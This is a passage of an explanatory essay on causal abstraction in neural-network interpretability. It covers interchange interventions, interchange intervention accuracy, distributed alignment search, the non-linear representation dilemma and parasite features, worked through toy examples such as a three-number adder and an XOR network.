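The state may also contain information that the network never uses. In a fully connected network, *z* influences *L* too, and a probe (a separate model trained to predict a variable from the activations) might recover *z* from *L*. If every swap gives the total that the hypothesis predicts, any information *L* contains about *z* has no effect on the output.

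### The alignment map

A full statement of the hypothesis needs an alignment map, which assigns a place in the network to each high-level variable and translates the activations there into values of that variable. In the adder, the map assigns the state *L* to *S* and translates the vector at *L* for the input (4, 5, 7) into 9. The vector for (3, 6, 7) may be different, but it must also translate into 9. If two inputs with different values of *x* + *y* produced the same vector at *L*, no translation would work and the hypothesis would fail. Most of the network's activations have no high-level counterpart, so the map ignores them.

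Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, and *Nᵢ* the values of all the network's variables once it has run under that intervention. Let *τ* be the translation of those values into high-level ones, and *ω*(*i*) the corresponding intervention on the high-level model *H*. Then *H* is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a high-level counterpart,

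$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention and running the high-level model with it. For the adder's left side, running the network on (1, 2, 3) with the source's value of *L* and translating the result gives *S* = 9 and an output of 12. For the right side, setting *S* to 9 in the two equations gives the same values.

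Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can build any alignment from three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Their example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Its hidden units compute ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*) and *a* + *b*, and the output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third unit, merge the first two, and reduce the merged value to a yes-or-no variable for whether *a* is at least as large as *b*. The resulting model outputs *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no.

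They present this model as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output on every ordinary input, but it fails their own condition. On the base (3, 8), the hidden units are (0, 5, 11) and the output is 8. On the source (9, 1), the first two units are (8, 0), which translates into "yes". After the swap, the high-level model outputs *a*, which is 3, but the network outputs (8 + 0 + 11)/2 = 9.5. The two units encode the size of the difference between *a* and *b* as well as its direction, and the output depends on the size. A high-level model with the variable *d* = |*a* − *b*| and the output (*a* + *b* + *d*)/2 predicts 9.5 and matches the network on every such swap. Two high-level models can therefore give the same output on every input even when only one of them describes how the network computes it.

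### Scoring an imperfect match

Large trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers need a graded version of the condition. In the general theory, they choose a measure of how closely the two sides of the equation agree, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the results into a score, such as averaging. They call *H* an approximate abstraction if the score passes a chosen cutoff.

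The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a single variable *S* and a set *P* of base and source pairs,

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[N\bigl(b;\,do(L=L(s))\bigr)=H\bigl(b;\,do(S=S(s))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

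Here *N*(…) and *H*(…) are the outputs of the network and the high-level model, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

An average also doesn't show how bad the failures are or where they occur. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that takes the largest mismatch over all interventions. If outputs can only match or not match, one failed swap in a million would give the worst possible score, while IIA would still round to 100%.

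Whether an IIA is high depends on how often a swap should change the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, whose input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match, so swapping in its state for the first decision should change the base's answer to True.

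With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source. Taking the two decisions from two different sources gives another 531,441 combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out the algorithm and confirmed that it matches the high-level model under all of these interventions.

A state that plays no part in the computation would still score well on this task. If all shapes are equally likely, a pair matches a third of the time, so base and source agree about the first pair in 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 of cases. In those cases the swap shouldn't change the answer, so an irrelevant state passes, which gives it an IIA of 56%. In the adder, an irrelevant state passes only when *x* + *y* is the same for base and source, in 6.7% of pairs. An IIA of 60% would therefore be almost no evidence in the hierarchical equality task but substantial evidence in the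 adder.

### Does BERT reason along a tree?

The main experiment by Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested a much larger high-level model. The task was natural-language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their dataset, MQNLI, consists of sentence pairs generated from templates with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. An algorithm labels each pair by working up a tree, computing the relations between words, then between phrases, then between the whole sentences. This algorithm is a causal model, so it gave the researchers a detailed hypothesis to test.

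They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, on the hardest version of the dataset. It reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network trained from scratch and 80.2% for the best earlier model, which had the tree built into its architecture. They wanted to know whether BERT did so well because its layers had come to approximate the tree.

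The experiments tested one node of the tree at a time. For the node that represents the relation between the object phrases, the base pair could be "Every baker eats some bread" and "Every baker eats some stale bread". Its label is neutral, because the bread might be fresh. The source pair could be "No professor sells an old book" and "No professor sells a book", which is also neutral, but here the first object phrase is the more specific one. If we transfer only that relation to the base, the tree model treats the first sentence's bread as the more specific kind and predicts entailment. If the transferred state instead carried the source's final label, the answer would stay neutral.

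Testing every location in BERT would have taken too long, so for each node the researchers tried only the hidden vectors above the relevant words and above two special tokens, layer by layer. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and swapped states between every ordered pair, a million pairs for each node and location.

They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between any two members gave the predicted label in both directions, rather than reporting IIA. They required at least one swap in the group to change the label, because otherwise an irrelevant state could pass the test. For almost every node, they found such a group in BERT with a significant number of examples, while the groups in the recurrent network were much smaller. For the object phrases, the best location was BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's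 object.

The abstraction holds exactly within such a group, which is a demanding standard. But the researchers found the group by looking at the results, so it doesn't show which new examples would behave the same way. They therefore claim only that BERT partially realises the tree's structure.

Probes trained on 12,800 examples could read off the relation between the object phrases at nearly all the locations tested, even after a correction for what the probe itself might have learned, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The relation was therefore available in many places where the network didn't use it in the way the tree model requires. Integrated gradients, applied to internal states, gave high scores to the locations where swaps succeeded, but these scores don't identify what the states represent.

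*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* turned the test into a training method. It proposed adjusting BERT's weights until swaps gave the results that the high-level model predicts. The hypothesis was that a network that fully represented the phrase relations would solve the task perfectly. Because this training itself produces a high IIA, a high IIA is evidence about what a network learned on its own only if the network was not trained this way.

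### Variables spread over many neurons

Geiger, Lu and colleagues swapped whole hidden vectors, which usually carry many variables at once. Swapping single neurons often doesn't isolate one variable either, because a network can spread a variable over several neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no variables, *p* and *q*, in two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8p - 0.6q, \qquad h_2 = 0.6p + 0.8q$$

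The next layer recovers *p* as 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ and *q* as −0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂. If *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 in the base, the neurons are (0.8, 0.6). If *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 in the source, they are (−0.6, 0.8). Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (−0.6, 0.6), from which the next layer recovers *p* = −0.12 and *q* = 0.84. This swap changes both variables, and neither has a proper value. Copying only the component along the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 0), from which the next layer recovers *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, so this swap replaces *p* with its source value and leaves *q* unchanged.

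In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns them:

1. Choose a site in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and a number of dimensions *k* for the variable.
2. Start with some rotation of the site's axes. The first *k* rotated axes are the candidate subspace.
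3. Pick a base and a source, and run the high-level model with the variable swapped to get the target output.
4. Run the network on the base, but copy the first *k* rotated coordinates from the source.
5. Use the gradient of the mismatch between the network's output and the target to adjust the rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, measure IIA on new ones.

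With *Q_k* for the matrix whose columns are the first *k* rotated axes, and *h_b* and *h_s* for the site's activations on base and source, step 4 sets

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + Q_k Q_k^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

When *k* is 1, this is the single-direction patch that Makelov and colleagues studied, so it can fail in the way they described. The search can select any subspace that produces the target outputs, including one that works through a normally dormant pathway. Measuring IIA on new pairs can reveal overfitting to the training pairs, but not this problem.

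DAS found perfect alignments in both of the experiments that introduced it. In one, the variable was whether two objects are equal, and in the other, whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The researchers then looked for smaller parts within the aligned subspaces. The entailment subspace consisted of separate representations of the two words' identities, but the equality subspace had no such parts.

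In the adder, if *L* stored *x* and *y* separately, swapping all of *L* would still give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the hypothesis that *L* holds their sum would pass. But one could then also swap only the part that stores *x*, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. A variable can therefore have perfect IIA even if the state holds only the values needed to compute it, which later layers combine. For word entailment, those values are the identities of the two words. The equality result is stronger evidence that the network had already computed the relation by that point.

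Researchers using DAS must also choose the size of the subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the straightforward solution of training separately for each size and keeping the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, replaced this search with a learned mask. The mask has a weight for each rotated coordinate that sets how much of its value comes from the source, and these weights are trained together with the rotation. According to the paper, for a site with *n* dimensions and *m* variables, DAS requires computation of order *n* × *m*, while the new version, called Boundless DAS, requires order *m*.

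On the MIB benchmark, DAS had much less success with the carried 1 than with the position of the correct option, possibly because no rotation can isolate the carry. Grant and colleagues generalize DAS by allowing any invertible function in place of the rotation. This could isolate variables that a rotation can't, but it also gives the search more ways to succeed.

### Narrowing the search

A learned rotation applies to one site at a time, and a language model has many possible sites (combinations of layer and token). *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) proposes a faster way to find the promising ones. The method compares the effects of swaps on the output and needs no gradients.

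In the adder's high-level model, swapping *S* changes the output by 6 when the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), and by −3 when the base is (2, 2, 2) and the source is (0, 1, 9). Swapping *z* changes it by 4 and by 7. Chang and colleagues call these lists of changes effect signatures. Swapping a state in the network also gives a signature, so a state whose swaps change the output by about 6 and −3 is a good candidate for *S*. In language models, the signatures record changes in output probabilities.

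PLOT matches all the variables to all the candidate sites together using optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of points to another over the least total distance. PLOT uses the squared distance between signatures. The resulting table of weights shows how strongly each variable corresponds to each site. One version of the method can leave irrelevant sites almost unmatched. Researchers can begin with whole layers or tokens and then repeat the matching within the best ones.

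To turn the weights into an intervention, PLOT moves each of the highest-ranked sites for a variable towards its source value, by an amount proportional to the site's weight times an overall strength. It chooses the number of sites and the strength that maximise IIA on one set of pairs, then reports IIA on another. When the sites have unequal weights, no single strength gives a full swap at every site. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the strength is 2, the first site overshoots its source value by half the distance and the second gets only halfway. Such an intervention may work well, but it is weaker evidence than a plain swap about what the states hold in ordinary runs, because it can put the network into states that no input produces.

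For a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, DAS restricted to the sites PLOT selected was as accurate as full DAS and ran about 3.6 times faster. For Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions, it stayed close to full DAS and ran about 20 times faster. PLOT's own interventions, which use no learned rotation, came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS on that task. Chang and colleagues add that a high IIA supports a correspondence on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

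### Patching as a special case

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that causal abstraction covers most of the methods that intervene on activations. They propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but note that some researchers also use "activation patch" for ablations or arbitrary changes to an activation. In their terms, mediation analysis uses a high-level model with three variables in a chain: the input, the mediator and the output. If the indirect effect of the chosen neurons equals the total effect, no part of the effect bypasses them, and the chain is an abstraction of the network for the pair of inputs being compared.

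Path patching adds a step by taking the receiver's new value from a run that already contains an intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention because one interchange supplies the value for another.

The high-level model for an ablation needs only the input, the output and a yes-or-no variable for whether the researcher has removed the component. It has no variable for the concept that the component supposedly carries, so an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how it does so.

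Causal scrubbing also starts from a high-level model, but it makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Interchange interventions also use sources in which the variable has a different value than in the base, and the high-level model has to predict the new output.

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Being able to control a network this way doesn't show that the network normally represents anything in that activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that an activation with the same value on every input can still be a useful place to steer from. Swapping its value between inputs would never change anything, so it carries no variable that the network uses.

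### How much of the high-level model the test uses

An interchange intervention is an activation patch paired with a prediction from a high-level model. The adder's high-level model predicts the number 12, which a researcher would not have guessed from either run alone. It also implies that *z* should keep its base value, and it helps the researcher choose input pairs for which rival hypotheses make different predictions. The drawback is that someone must write down an algorithm for the task before studying the network, which nobody can do for many of the things that language models do.

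Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, argue that the test doesn't require a full high-level model. IIA depends only on the output that the model gives after an intervention, not on its variables or equations, so a researcher could state the expected outputs directly. For example, a base question might have options labelled X, C, P and A, with the correct option second, while the correct option in the source question is fourth. If a subspace carries the position of the correct option, replacing its value with the one from the source question should change the answer from C to A. To predict this, a researcher needs the labels and the rule that the source's position replaces the base's, but not an account of how the network finds the correct option.

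Their method learns a subspace from such a declaration and infers the source's position from the network's answer, so it needs no answer key. On the MIB benchmark, it performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. A version also trained for control produced an answer the researcher chose in 94.8% of new cases, without a source prompt.

This makes the method easier to apply, but it also shows that a single-variable IIA can confirm only a little of an algorithm. The multiple-choice result would support the claim that a subspace carries the position of the correct option and that later layers use the position to pick a label. It would not show how the network found the position. The reduction in work is smaller when the variable is itself the result of a calculation. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that listing the possible answers for the carry in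 two-digit addition requires solving the sum.

A high-level model with several variables makes further predictions. In the adder, one could take *S* from (4, 5, 7) and the state that holds *z* from (0, 1, 9), and the output should be 9 + 9 = 18. One could also test whether swapping *x* in an earlier layer changes *L* to the vector for the new sum. Each test checks a different part of the proposed structure that a list of expected answers for one variable doesn't cover. But even a network that passes all these tests might be doing something else. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network implements it.

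## Whether a passed test singles out one explanation

If a network can pass every interchange test for an algorithm without implementing it, how strongly a pass supports that algorithm as the explanation depends on how many rival explanations would also pass. Researchers can count the rival explanations for a very small network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". To explain the network, one has to identify which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

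They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations and the gates before it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

An invented example shows how the same activations can support several interpretations. Suppose two neurons have the values *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*:

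| *a* | *b* | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count the first neuron as "on" above 0.5 and the second as "on" above 2.5, they compute OR and AND, and XOR is 1 when the first is on and the second is off. If we set both thresholds to 1.5, the first neuron copies *b* and the second copies *a*, and XOR is 1 when they differ.

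Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. They tried to match each algorithm's gates to every group of neurons and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

The figure of 45,543 is less worrying than it looks, because those interpretations only had to fit the activations, and a circuit can be counted again as part of a larger circuit that also works. The 159 alignments are more worrying, because each one passed every swap. But XOR has only four inputs, so apart from some added noise there are 16 pairs of base and source, each with two possible outputs. A wrong alignment therefore has far fewer chances to fail than it would on the three-digit adder, which has a million pairs and 28 possible outputs.

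The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models also do many things with the same neurons, so they may have fewer explanations too. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

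Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind if several explanations work. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities and make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, preferring the simplest wasn't enough to identify one in these experiments.

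### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The search for alignments in the XOR network covered groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

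1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

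The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they can take when the algorithm runs on some input, including values they can take after earlier swaps. Interchange interventions are of this kind.

The adder shows informally why this holds. A network could add *y* and *z* first and never compute *S* = *x* + *y*. By the second assumption, the activations at a layer identify the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate *S* from them and write it into one coordinate. It can use the spare coordinates to record which input the network received. Swapping *S* from the source (4, 5, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3) then produces coordinates that amount to "the input was (1, 2, 3), and *S* is 9", a combination that no ordinary run produces.

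To finish the run, the map has to translate this combination back into activations, and ordinary runs barely constrain how it does so. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 12, so the map can translate the combination into those. The network then passes the test for *S*, even though the map did the addition and determined the answer.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks. They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

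A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it by training, so the paper also includes experiments. The first used the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, the IIA for the equality variables fell substantially in the network's third layer, which one might take as evidence about where the network represents them. With a flexible non-linear map, however, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. For one algorithm, whose variable was a copy of the first object, the IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this variable.

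The second set of experiments used indirect object identification (IOI) and four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person introduced. Only the two larger models learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights.

The theorem can't explain that result, because a random network violates the fifth assumption. The trained map must have supplied the ability that the network lacked. A network that can't do the task can therefore still reach an IIA of 100%.

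Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, while one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for.

### Restricting the map

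The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, and Muratore and Mathis cite the 2025 theorem as a reason to do so. This restriction rules out little if language models encode their variables linearly anyway. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as non-linear. Sutter and colleagues cite the circular arrangement of the days of the week, found by Engels and colleagues, as an example of non-linear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts the features that Engels and colleagues found as linear but multi-dimensional.

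*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in a layer. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take "is".

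We can also describe the state by two new coordinates, the first number and the second minus the first. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying the new first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0), which translates back into (1, 1). The verb coordinate is now positive, so the network will continue "the man" with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although only the change of coordinates connects them. If the new coordinates only rotated the space, a swap along one direction could raise the verb coordinate by at most 1, from −1 to the boundary at 0. These coordinates also stretch the space, which lets the swap raise it by 2.

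The researchers trained maps to produce this nonsensical rule in Pythia-1B. Rotations had some effect, and rotations followed by a linear map of two coordinates had a strong effect. The researchers also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction of each kind and the inputs separate cleanly enough. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

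Nobody would propose that rule for English, so the more important case is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. On the MIB benchmark, rotations had mostly failed to isolate this variable. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested whether the network actually used what the maps had found:

- They moved the state to points all over the two-dimensional space. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. For a variable that the model does use, the number of the subject in ordinary English agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.
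- They deleted both dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions.
- They trained other maps to link the carry to changes of amounts other than 10, and this worked too.

The evidence that this feature is spurious is strong but not conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that other components may compensate for the deletion and that they have no precise definition of "unrelated" directions. Carrying changes the tens digit, so the two directions are related in the task, unlike gender and verb number. The illusory directions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case of parasite features.

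### Testing on new inputs and preferring simple maps

One could also require the map to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences for the IOI task, IIA on the test sentences was low. This test detects maps that have memorised their training inputs. But Sutter and colleagues' other maps generalised to new inputs of the same kind, and the parasite features had their effects on held-out test sets. A false link between two directions can hold for every input, and testing on more inputs won't reveal such a link.

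A third option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the IOI task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

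Sutter and colleagues find this reason for trusting the linear map intuitive but say that they can't justify it formally. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights still works as a control. If the same search succeeds equally well on both, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

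### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the claims go further than the evidence. They sort the claims and the evidence by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
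|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this prompt. What change to its activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run |

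Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. For example, researchers often label the features of a sparse autoencoder with short descriptions. If a description predicts when the feature is active on new text, that is evidence of association, but it doesn't show that the feature plays the causal role the description suggests. Ablating a circuit provides evidence from the second rung, which supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but not the claim that this circuit is *the* mechanism.

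The paper's abstract describes counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a neural network, though, one more run on the same prompt settles whether a particular change to the activations would have caused a refusal. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test, such as what the model would have done if it had regarded the request as harmless. Testing that claim requires first knowing which change to the activations amounts to regarding the request as harmless.

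The ladder doesn't show whether the evidence fits only one answer, so Joshi and colleagues also require researchers to state their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and their *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that their experiments can't distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value.

In the adder, a swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives 9 whether the state *L* supplies *x* or *y*, so after that swap both hypotheses belong to the same equivalence class. A second swap, from (4, 6, 7), separates them, because the result should be 9 if *L* supplies *x* and 10 if it supplies *y*.

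More data won't help if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the examples, because no analysis of those examples can show which of the two a feature represents. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat identifiability as relative to what researchers can vary. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

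### How precisely a score is known

Even a well-defined estimand has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers often report a single score from a few thousand interventions, with no margin of error, after checking the results along the way and adjusting the experiment. The proposed remedy is to define each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs *X* and a stated distribution of interventions *I*:

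$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

*Y* is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether a swap gave the predicted output, so *θ* can be an IIA or an average patching effect. If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within *ε* of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

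For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 738 tests. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In one kind, the researcher places a series of imaginary bets for each possible value of *θ*. The bets would be fair if that value were correct, and for 95% confidence the value is rejected if the winnings reach 20 times the stake. These intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little, and they cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original distribution.

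One experiment compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a version that kept only 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. It swapped some of the remaining neurons' values between images and checked whether the two versions still agreed. With the best method of choosing which neurons to keep, they agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Readers therefore can't learn much from a fidelity score unless they know the distribution of interventions used to measure it.

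Asiaee also tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads. Restoring them recovered 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour on average, and the method certified all five as recovering at least 95%. The score counts a patch that pushes the output the wrong way as 0, so it doesn't measure how much harm such patches do. More importantly, because all five passed, certification doesn't settle which of them describes the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not the identification problem of whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

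### Refuting a claim and excluding its rivals

A claim about internal states can be testable in the sense that an intervention could prove it wrong, without being testable in the sense that interventions could establish it over its rivals. The claim that *L* holds *x* + *y* predicts an output for every pair of inputs, so a single wrong output refutes it as an exact claim. If the claim is only that IIA exceeds 90%, Asiaee's method can show whether there have been enough runs to decide.

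Even refutation depends on how much the researcher commits to beforehand:

| Claim | Can swaps refute it? | What remains possible after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| This state, translated by this fixed map, plays the role of *S* | Yes | Other states or maps also pass, or the map joins unrelated directions |
| Some rotation of this layer isolates *S* | Failed searches count against it, but may have missed the right rotation | The same, with more maps to choose from |
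| Some invertible map of this layer isolates *S* | No, if the assumptions of the 2025 theorem hold | Any algorithm that solves the task |

Under those assumptions, the third claim is true whatever the network computes, so it is not a serious hypothesis about the network. A researcher who starts with rotations and turns to more flexible maps whenever the rotations fail is moving towards that claim.

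To support one hypothesis over another, researchers need an intervention for which the two make different predictions. In the adder, changing *y* in the source input was enough to distinguish *x* from *y*. For the carried 1, both hypotheses predicted that the swaps would succeed, so a high IIA couldn't decide between them. Deleting the two dimensions was more informative. If the network used them for carrying, and nothing else compensated, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it barely changed.

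Such comparisons cover only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Méloux and colleagues could exhaustively search a network with six hidden neurons, but nobody can do that for a language model.

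## The case for a separate category, tested on borderline methods

Interventions can refute a claim about an internal state even when they can't rule out every rival. An advocate of a separate category can build an argument on this:

1. The category of an explanation depends on the kind of claim it makes.
2. Interventions on activations support causal claims about mediating states, the internal states through which an input affects the output.
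3. Further interventions can refute those claims.
4. Input attribution makes no claims of this kind.
5. Therefore, explanations based on interventions on activations form a category of their own.

The first premise is partly a matter of choice, the second is too broad as stated, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth.

### Sorting explanations by their claims

The classical taxonomies mostly sort methods by practical matters, such as whether a method needs access to the model's internals. That suits people choosing a method, and a taxonomy does not have to sort methods by what they claim. Doing so could also produce far too many categories. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second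 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions. If each such question had its own category, integrated gradients alone would belong to several.

A coarser comparison avoids this. Both results relate the two inputs to the output. The input baseline is a setting within that claim, and changing it doesn't make either result a claim about a hidden layer. We can therefore group explanations by the variables they connect and by the evidence that would count against them, and treat finer distinctions as subdivisions. Mueller and colleagues, for example, sort interpretability studies by whether the mediator is a whole layer, a neuron or attention head, or a direction in activation space.

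This shows that a taxonomy can sort methods by their claims, but not that it must. Sorting by claims helps someone who wants to know what to conclude from an explanation. Someone who can only query a model needs to know which methods work without access to its internals. A taxonomy can have an axis for each need, so premise 1 is reasonable as a proposal for one axis among several.

### States that carry nothing

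Suppose a component outputs 5 whatever the input is, and the final layer adds this 5 to the result. Setting the component to zero lowers the output by 5, so the component affects the output. But the input doesn't affect the component, so the component can't be a mediator. Premise 2 is therefore false of ablation and steering, because both can change the output through such a component.

The obvious fix is to restrict the premise to interventions that take the replacement value from a run on another input, as activation patching, path patching and interchange interventions do. Swapping the constant component between inputs replaces 5 with 5, which changes nothing. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect more broadly, allowing any replacement value, including zero and averages. By their definition, zeroing the constant component would show an indirect effect of 5. That is a fair measure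 of the component's influence, but it counts the component as a mediator even though no effect of the input passes through it.

Patched runs can still combine states that no input produces together, so a claim of mediation based on them may be wrong. But it is the right kind of claim, which is all that premise 2 requires.

### Refuting an explanation by changing inputs

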